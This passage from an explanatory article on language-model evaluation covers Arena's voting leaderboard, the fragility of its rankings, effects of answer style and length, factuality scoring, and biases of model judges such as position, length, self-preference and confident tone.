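If A and B are the only models, A leads by 35 points. Adding C brings the totals to 110 wins for A, 145 for B and 45 for C. The fit now puts B about 92 points ahead of A and predicts that B will beat A 63% of the time, although A still wins 55% of their comparisons. This happens because everyone prefers B to C, which gives B easy wins. More votes wouldn't fix the error, because it comes from describing two groups with one scale.

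A single scale can also hide circular preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one language group prefers model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each by 80% to 20%. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

A model's place in real rankings also depends on which other models are included. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 Arena votes to compare rankings with and without each family of models. Including one family could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Removing an equal number of votes at random accounted for some of these shifts, but not all.

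Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. A few poorer students badly need the information, but each of their votes counts the same as one from a mildly annoyed user, so training on the pooled votes would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less.

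Evaluators can catch some of these problems by publishing the actual and predicted win rates for every pair of models, along with separate scores for groups that may disagree. Khalaf and colleagues go further and replace the ranking with a set of top models that together serve different groups. When they pooled Arena's votes, the set contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they divided the votes by language and protected the worst-served group, the set also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

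### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the top model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another.

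In both votes, one of the GPT-4 previews lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets move the scores more than most votes do because the fit gives them a very low probability.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes, and three reversals changed the leader in the Arena data. When they removed votes instead, they had to remove five to change the leader, while Huang and colleagues had removed only two, which shows that these methods don't always find the smallest set of votes.

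Both teams chose the votes for their effect, so these results don't show that two careless voters are likely to change the winner. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. Across seven datasets, making two neighboring models swap places with their confidence intervals fully separated took on average about 13 times as many changes as a swap alone. In the Arena data, swapping the models at ranks 22 and 23 this way took 19 removals instead of two.

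The rankings are fragile largely because the leading models are so close. This isn't peculiar to language models or their voters, since Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games would change the top NBA team. By contrast, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. They credit the questions and the raters, but MT-bench also had only six models, and wider gaps between them would also make the leader harder to change.

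When a few votes decide first place, it is most sensible to report a tie. According to Hays and colleagues, Arena published confidence intervals as of March 2026 but didn't allow models to share a rank.

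## Public leaderboards built on blind votes

Arena is the best-known public leaderboard for language models, and developers often cite their scores on it. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. Visitors use its chatbots for free.

### From a prompt to a published score

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example types a question about the deposit into Arena's battle mode. Two unnamed models answer side by side. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison instead of a score because it is hard to hold so many visitors to one grading standard. The tenant can send more messages before choosing the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad", but conversations averaged only 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. Arena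 reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't affect the ranking.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least one of the two models in each battle to be publicly available. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models. In the rest, one answer may come from an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a codename.

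Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that caps the number of copies of the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tries to identify the model, for example by asking its name. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. These filters also defend against cheating, which Fleisig and colleagues estimate could raise a model by up to 45 places in a ranking of 55.

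Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes, with extra terms for length and formatting. It gives less weight to frequent pairings so that they don't dominate the result. Arena adds a model to the leaderboard once the model has at least 1,000 votes and its score is stable.

Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from people who came only to chat. Arena turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, which makes them more informative, but the votes had two new biases. People favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena estimates both effects in the regression and corrects for them.

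### How close the leaders are, and who pays

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on text models and ranked 427 of them. The last column below converts each score into the share of battles that the leader should win:

| Rank | Model | Score | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 52.9% |
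| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 53.7% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,493 | 54.9% |

A visitor who compared the first and fifteenth models on ten prompts probably could not tell which was ranked higher. In September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, listed a margin of error of ±5 points for a model with 27,189 votes and ±4 points for one with 72,099. If the two leading Gemini models each have a margin of ±5 points, their 7-point gap is at the edge of statistical significance.

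Arena sells the companies it ranks, and other businesses, detailed analyses of how its visitors respond to models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, less than a year after it began selling these evaluations. Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep the largest developers happy, but also to protect the ranking's reputation, because few companies would pay for data from a leaderboard that nobody trusted. Outsiders can check some of its work because the scoring code and part of the data are public.

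### Why the votes are worth having

A model may do well on a fixed set of test questions from memory if its developer trained on them, deliberately or by accident. This is less of a risk on Arena because visitors keep bringing new questions. They also know what they wanted from the answer, and they vote without seeing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

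These advantages are limited. New prompts often resemble old ones, so a developer can still train for the kinds of questions that visitors ask. A regular visitor may recognize a model from its style. In the mathematical comparisons described earlier, visitors sometimes chose a wrong answer over a right one. The scores are also relative, so they can't show whether people are more satisfied than they were a year ago, especially when their standards are rising.

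### What wins votes

Length affects votes on Arena far more than formatting does. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original version of the analysis by Li and colleagues, reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. Between otherwise equal models, an answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in length would win about 56% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the same lead in bold text.

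Adjusting for length and formatting moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th (several models had tied for 6th). Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o, stayed first.

In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a language model classified the emotional tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but stronger models may have written many of them. Once the regression accounted for the model, length and formatting, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. "Very negative" answers also beat "negative" ones 65% of the time. The published example of a very negative answer is a flat denial that anyone ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, so some of these wins may have gone to answers that were blunt but correct.

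Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They measured the formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary of the text each voter saw. For vocabulary, they averaged the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch of an answer, so that long answers wouldn't score lower just because they repeat common words.

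Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links to winning. With all the other features in the regression, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one of vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. Between equal models, those figures mean win rates of about 52.6% and 53.9%. Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, but this can't be compared directly with Arena's result because the two teams measured length differences differently.

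The features also overlap because longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. Before the researchers added length and language to the regression, the figure for bold text was 20.4%. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect the precise terms that a well-informed answer needs.

Bold text mattered much less when the voter had sent more than one message:

| Feature | Higher odds of winning after one message | After several messages |
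|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headers | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | 16.2% | 13.7% |

Only the changes for bold text and headers were statistically significant. People may pay less attention to layout as they learn more about the models. But they choose whether to continue a conversation, so longer conversations may differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the question.

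Compar:IA adjusts its public leaderboard for length and formatting by default, and the adjustment can change which model comes first. On 27 July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these positions:

| Model | Rank on votes alone | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

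A visitor who looked only at the default page would see GPT-5.3 in first place, although French voters had ranked 46 models above it.

To test whether adjusting for formatting makes the ranking more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their raw and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks. The adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the changes was statistically significant. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. The adjusted order will seem more believable to someone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is better than Mistral Medium, but the index covers neither model. The results don't support the idea that adjusting for style makes a ranking a better measure of ability. Stronger models may lay out their answers better, so the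 researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena score. The score came from a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which the public couldn't download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version did worse when Arena adjusted for style and tone, so these probably accounted for part of its high score.

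Arena replied that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 battle results, added the public version to the site and tightened the rules. A developer that wants a score published before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if the two differ.

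The public version ranked 260th of 427 models in November 2026. Many newer models ranked above it, as did some older ones, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (236th) and Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B (252nd).

The new rule ensures that a published score describes a model people can use. But a developer can still tune a model to win votes and then release it. The score would then be accurate, but every user would get the behavior that won the votes, whether or not it is useful.

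### Private variants and unequal shares of data

Later that month, the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized Arena's treatment of developers more generally. Its researchers came from several universities and from Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that publishing only the best result inflates the score.

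A simple calculation shows that if all 27 variants were equally good and each got 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring one would be about 22 points above its true level by chance. On today's leaderboard, a 22-point gain would lift the sixth-ranked model almost level with the first.

Arena disputed the criticism. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had already described the testing of unreleased models in its rules, and any developer may test several variants. Willison notes that visitors enjoy trying models early. Arena lists a score only for the variant that the company releases, and since September 2025 it has labeled that score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. Adding 27,000 new votes to 1,000 lucky ones shrinks the 22-point error from luck to less than one point.

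New votes don't remove every advantage of private testing, though. When the variants differ in real appeal, the developer learns which one visitors prefer, and later votes will confirm the choice. A company that tests 27 variants is more likely to find a popular one than a company that tests two. Its customers benefit if they want the same things as Arena's visitors, but if the visitors chose longer answers without noticing the errors in them, the company has picked the wrong variant.

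The paper also found that some developers received far more data than others. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 models with published weights had received 29.7% combined. Arena says its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. This answers the charge that extra appearances directly raise a score, because a model that appears rarely gets a less certain score but not a systematically lower one.

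The weighting doesn't make access to the data more equal. Arena shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* allowed them samples of up to 20% of the votes. A developer whose models are in more battles can therefore learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and like. Some inequality was also deliberate, because the April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed new and leading public models to appear more often.

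Arena became more open after the dispute. The paper had criticized Arena for retiring models without announcing it. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to list retired models publicly from June 2025 and, from July, to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names. Under the current rules, it promises to publish only "a fraction of the data" that Arena collects, and developers still receive the results for unreleased variants privately.

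### Adding factual accuracy to the score

Style control can't tell whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with a check of the facts:

1. Arena picks battles at random and extracts the separate claims in each answer. It keeps only clear, objective claims that a web search could settle. The US president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job doesn't.
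2. Several AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects their estimates using a set of claims whose truth it already knows.
3. It averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1.
4. It fits one set of scores to these results and the human votes together.

For two answers with average probabilities $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$, the result in the third step is

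$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar p_A-\bar p_B)/\tau}}$$

Arena sets $\tau$ so that these results vary about as much as the human votes do. If $\tau$ were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get a result of 0.73 against one averaging 0.85.

Some answers contain nothing to check, so Arena needs rules for those cases:

| Which answers contain checkable claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | The answer with the higher average does better |
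| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither | Only the human vote counts |

In the last step, Arena chooses the scores $\theta$ that minimize

$$L(\theta) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\theta)$$

together with a small penalty on extreme scores. Each $L$ is a Bradley–Terry loss, which is larger when the scores predict the results badly. The weight $w$ is 25% by default.

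Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that giving factual accuracy a 25% weight is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. A 100% weight would reward models for avoiding claims, because an answer with no checkable claims has no errors. Arena also warns that its fact-checking is stricter than most people would be.

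For the launch, the system checked more than 2 million claims, about 1.3 million from ordinary text battles and 700,000 from battles between models that could search the web. Answers in the text battles averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. Answers with web search averaged nearly ten claims, and 89% were true. The two groups of questions were different, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of search itself.

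A model's popularity and its accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. As the weight on accuracy increased, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply, and most open-weight models also fell. OpenAI was the only developer whose models had become steadily more accurate, and Google's most accurate models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series.

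The default ranking leaves out accuracy. On 22 November, its top 15 included no OpenAI models. Someone choosing a model to answer factual questions could overlook a more accurate one because visitors found its answers less appealing.

The results also depend on how well the agents check claims. An agent that relies on the same web pages as the model may accept the same common mistake.

### What a weighted average lets a model trade away

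With only two models, and leaving aside the small penalty, the combined ranking predicts that the first will win

$$p = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,f$$

of the time, where $v$ is its share of the votes and $f$ is its average result on facts. If it gets 60% of the votes, it stays ahead unless its result on facts falls below 20%. If it gets 51% of the votes, it loses the lead once its result on facts falls below 47%. Accuracy can therefore easily change the order of the top models, whose vote shares against one another are close to even. This supports Arena's claim that an inaccurate model is very unlikely to come first. Further down, where the gaps are wider, a well-liked model can stay ahead of a much more accurate one.

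True claims can also dilute an error within a single answer. Suppose the warm answer to the tenant makes ten checkable claims, including the wrong deadline, and the curt one makes three, all true. If the agents judge every claim correctly and with certainty, the warm answer averages 0.90 and the curt one 1.00. Adding ten trivial but true claims would raise the warm answer's average to 0.95, and the tenant would still miss the deadline. The average counts every claim equally, regardless of the harm a false one would do. Longer answers already tend to win votes, and padding them with easy facts could improve their factuality result too.

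The fact-check is also unlikely to penalize vague answers. An answer that only told the tenant to look up the deadline might contain no checkable claims, in which case it would tie with an answer that gave the right date. Arena relies on human votes to penalize the vague answer, but the tenant may not realize that the other model's date was correct.

Arena argues that people would choose a short, fully accurate answer over a fuller one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. A legal deadline can be such a case, and claims about law and government were the least accurate of any field Arena examined. A company choosing a model for legal advice could set a minimum standard of accuracy and compare votes only among the models that meet it, so that a model's popularity would not make up for wrong deadlines.

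## Automated metrics and model judges as substitutes for human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers use automatic scores for many everyday comparisons between model versions. The oldest scores are based on how many words a response shares with a reference text, and most newer ones come from another language model.

### Why counting shared words fails

BLEU, a metric for translations, and ROUGE, a metric for summaries, compare an answer with a reference that a person wrote. The simplest version of ROUGE counts the individual words that the two texts share, and BLEU also counts shared sequences of up to four words.

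| Summary | Deadline | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant must file the claim within sixty days. | Wrong | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Renters have 30 days to sue. | Right | 0.13 | 0 |

The first summary shares eight of its nine words with the reference, and the second shares only "days". Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that newer metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. These can match "renters" with "tenants", but they still need a reference, which open-ended tasks such as writing condolence letters don't have.

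### How to run a model judge

A model judge doesn't need a reference answer. The evaluator gives it the user's prompt, two unlabeled answers and a list of criteria, and asks for a short explanation that ends in a verdict. The evaluator then swaps the answers and asks again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and told the judges to ignore the answers' order and length. A judge can also score one answer at a time, usually against a rubric.

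*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to combine the two verdicts. Each verdict becomes a number from +2, if the answer shown first is much better, to −2, if the answer shown second is much better. If $v_1$ is the verdict with the warm tenancy answer first and $v_2$ is the verdict with it second, then

$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

Here $q$ estimates the judge's preference for the warm answer, and $b$ estimates its preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge scores the warm answer +2 (much better) when it comes first but 0 (a tie) when it comes second. Both $q$ and $b$ are then 1, so half of the +2 score came from the order.

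The main attraction of model judges is that they cost less than human raters. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 judgments by Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7.28, about what HELM Instruct paid people to rate ten answers. Typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text, were cheaper still, and the typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much as they did.

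### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

MT-Bench, which used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 two-turn questions, made model judges popular in 2023. Its main result, as cited in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), was that GPT-4 agreed with people 80 to 85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (81 to 82%).

AlpacaEval used about 800 prompts and compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Long answers did well, so its developers added a length-controlled version, which uses a regression much like the one Arena later applied to human votes.

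Arena-Hard followed in April 2024. For LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the team sorted 200,000 prompts from Arena's visitors into topics, had a model score them on seven criteria such as specificity and complexity, and took 500 prompts from the best topics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer to each prompt, then compared the tested model's answer with an older GPT-4's in both orders. LMSYS compared the three benchmarks on 20 leading models:

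| | MT-Bench | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments per model | 160 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $25 |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Pairs of models with non-overlapping margins of error | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with Arena, with credit only for confident differences | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |

MT-Bench's rank correlation is almost as high as Arena-Hard's, even though MT-Bench couldn't separate most pairs of models. When the models tested range widely in quality, a benchmark can get the overall order roughly right and still be useless for choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

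### Judge benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks test the judges themselves. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on several of them. MT-Bench's comparisons record what experts preferred, whereas in each pair on JudgeBench (2025) one answer is objectively correct. These are four of the judges, with ties left out:

| Judge | Released | Agreement with experts on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
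|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Over two years, model judges became much better at recognizing a correct answer but barely better at predicting what experts prefer. Disagreement among the experts probably explains much of this plateau. Judges that do well on one task also don't reliably do well on the other. When Norman and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with expert preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests recognition of correct answers. They recommend testing a judge on both kinds of data before using it.

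Whether an answer follows detailed instructions is harder to judge. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions with several requirements each and asked judges to rank about seven answers to each one. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people. Ignoring ties, this means Gemini ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%. Judges often missed broken requirements and had more trouble with subjective requirements, such as style, than with objective ones. They also did worse as the answers got better, which is a problem when comparing two strong models.

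### The order of the answers

To measure position bias, an evaluator shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. Some changes are random, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The remainder was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All eight typed decision models had a clear position bias, although every prompt told them to ignore the order.

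Position bias can be much larger when the answers are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues had four model judges, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.1, choose between two summaries of equal length, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges favored the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before both summaries and the second when it came after them.

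Position bias can also differ widely between models of similar age. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Evaluators therefore need to test their chosen judge on their own material. Repeating the same prompt isn't enough to detect position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, yet it had the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

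The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie, which makes sense because reversed verdicts carry little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the judges' first verdicts matched the reference 47 to 51% of the time on pairs where the verdict reversed, and 60 to 69% on the others. But if a judge reverses half its verdicts, the evaluator loses half the data. Zarei and colleagues let judges call the summaries equal and had them assess each criterion before choosing, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%. They measured only whether judges were consistent, so the judges may still have disagreed with people.

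### Length

Padding an answer with words that add no information tests whether a judge rewards length for its own sake. In MT-Bench's 2023 tests, Claude and GPT-3.5 chose the padded version more than 90% of the time. However, all five of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study marked answers down for padding, often by enough to reject the better answer when it was the padded one.

Longer answers still tend to win ordinary comparisons, though sometimes only slightly more often than shorter ones. The longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary initially won 74% of the time. The researchers then had a program count the words and ask for revisions until each summary was close to a tenth of its article's length, and the figure dropped to 57%. Some of the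 earlier wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

In LMSYS's tests on Arena-Hard, telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in detail raised its win rate from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. Telling it to be chatty also made its answers longer but left the win rate at 28%. The judge apparently responded to the added detail rather than the length.

Evaluators can limit the length of answers, as Zarei and colleagues did, or adjust for length with a regression, as AlpacaEval does. They should check the direction of the bias first, because a fixed penalty for length would increase the bias of a judge that already gives padded answers lower scores.

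### The judge's own model family

A model judge may often pick answers from its own family because it is biased or because those answers are the best. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing how judges from four families of open models, dating from about 2024, voted on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a lift of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

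Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have suggested a bias of 16 points, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest. The same method would have found no bias in Yi, whose answers were the weakest, although its true lift was also 7.6 points. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token. Accounting for this removed 61% of the family effect in their regression, so the bias may come partly from judges favoring familiar text.

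Newer judges still show this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward their own model families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias in rubric grading too. But when Yang and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, some favored their own answers and others marked them down.

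*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A better correction is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison, or to average the verdicts of judges from several families. Yang and colleagues cut the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges compare separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict.

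When a judge compares the same model before and after RLHF, both answers come from one model family, so much of this bias should cancel. A separate problem arises if the judge also labeled the training data, because its verdicts would then partly measure how well the model had learned to produce answers that judge rates highly.

### Confident tone

For this test, an evaluator makes a wrong answer sound certain and a right one sound hesitant. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, did this with 500 factual questions. In a separate test, they added invented citations to wrong answers. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer:

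| Judge | Confident wrong answer | After the judge critiques its verdict | Wrong answer with fake citation | With a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Tone alone rarely misled the judges, and some of the remaining errors may have had other causes. Fake citations misled them much more often. A warning helped more with fake citations than self-critique did, because judges critiquing their own verdicts often identified the citation as fake but still found no bias in the verdict.

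The test is easiest for a judge that already knows the answer, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to creative writing or conversation. Other studies suggest that tone matters more when there is no clear fact to check. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the verdict's probability by 0.04 to 0.11 under a standard prompt. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models grade interview answers with identical technical content. Llama 70B credited none of the hesitant answers with clear understanding but praised five of the eleven confident ones for exceptional competence or deep understanding.

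*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) also found that every model judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that honestly expressed uncertainty. An evaluator who relied on such a judge would favor a model that had learned not to express uncertainty. Checking factual claims separately, before comparing the answers, avoids some of this problem.

### Why more judges help less than expected

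*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting does little to improve accuracy because judges tend to make the same errors. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Under the paper's model of such votes, a correlation of 0.5 between the judges would reduce that to 81.6%, barely better than one judge. Judges from different developers may share fewer errors, but an evaluator should measure the overlap before adding more judges.

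### Reward models that cast votes

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before visitors have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes. AutoEval takes prompts and answers from real battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to score both answers. The difference between the two scores becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Arena combines these fractional votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking in the usual way, in less than an hour. The score carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

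To test the method, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released afterward. The rank correlation with their later live scores was above 0.98. MT-Bench has already shown that a high rank correlation can hide poor separation between neighbors, so the accuracy by size of gap is more informative:

| True gap between two models | Stronger model's expected win rate | How often AutoEval picks the stronger model |
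|---|---|---|
| More than 15 points | Above 52.2% | 100% |
| More than 10 points | Above 51.4% | Over 90% |
| Less than 5 points | Below 50.7% | Live votes can't tell the models apart either |

Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 9,500 direct votes. AutoEval can reliably pick a shortlist from dozens of candidate models, but it can't determine which model ranks first, because Arena's top 15 models in November were only about two or three points apart on average.

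Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But on Wen and colleagues' instruction-following benchmark, every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2, far behind the general models. The two comparisons used different reward models and also tested different skills. Predicting a vote requires knowing what people like, while the benchmark requires noticing which instructions an answer broke.

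AutoEval therefore misses the same errors that voters miss. If visitors choose well-presented answers with wrong tax calculations, the reward model learns to favor such answers too, and a correlation of 0.98 with their votes won't reveal the mistakes. Voters' tastes also change, so Arena has to keep retraining the model on recent votes.

### How human disagreement limits the comparison

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (August 2026) compared model judges with human raters in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. Two model judges did the same.

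| | People and judges | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Without ties | 76.3% | 65.1% |

An example shows how people could have agreed with the judges more than with one another. Suppose 70% of people prefer the warm answer in every pair. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, because both prefer the warm answer in 49% of cases and both prefer the curt one in 9%. A judge that always picks the warm answer will agree with a random person 70% of the time.

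No judge could score above 70% against those raters. The 70% also doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a person. If the warm answer gives the wrong deadline and most people miss it, the judge still gets credit for repeating their mistake. Evaluators should therefore report kappa and how often people agree with one another alongside any figure for a judge.

Ties lowered all the figures in the first row. Human raters called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one judge did so for 0.6% of pairs and the other for 7.4%. When the two judges agreed, they matched human raters 83.2% of the time, again excluding ties. An evaluator could accept those shared verdicts and send the remaining pairs, about a quarter of the total, to human raters.

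### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An evaluator can also use people to measure the judge's average error and subtract it, a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 60% of 5,000 pairs. On another 400 random pairs from the same source, the judge again says 60%, but people say 55%. The corrected estimate is

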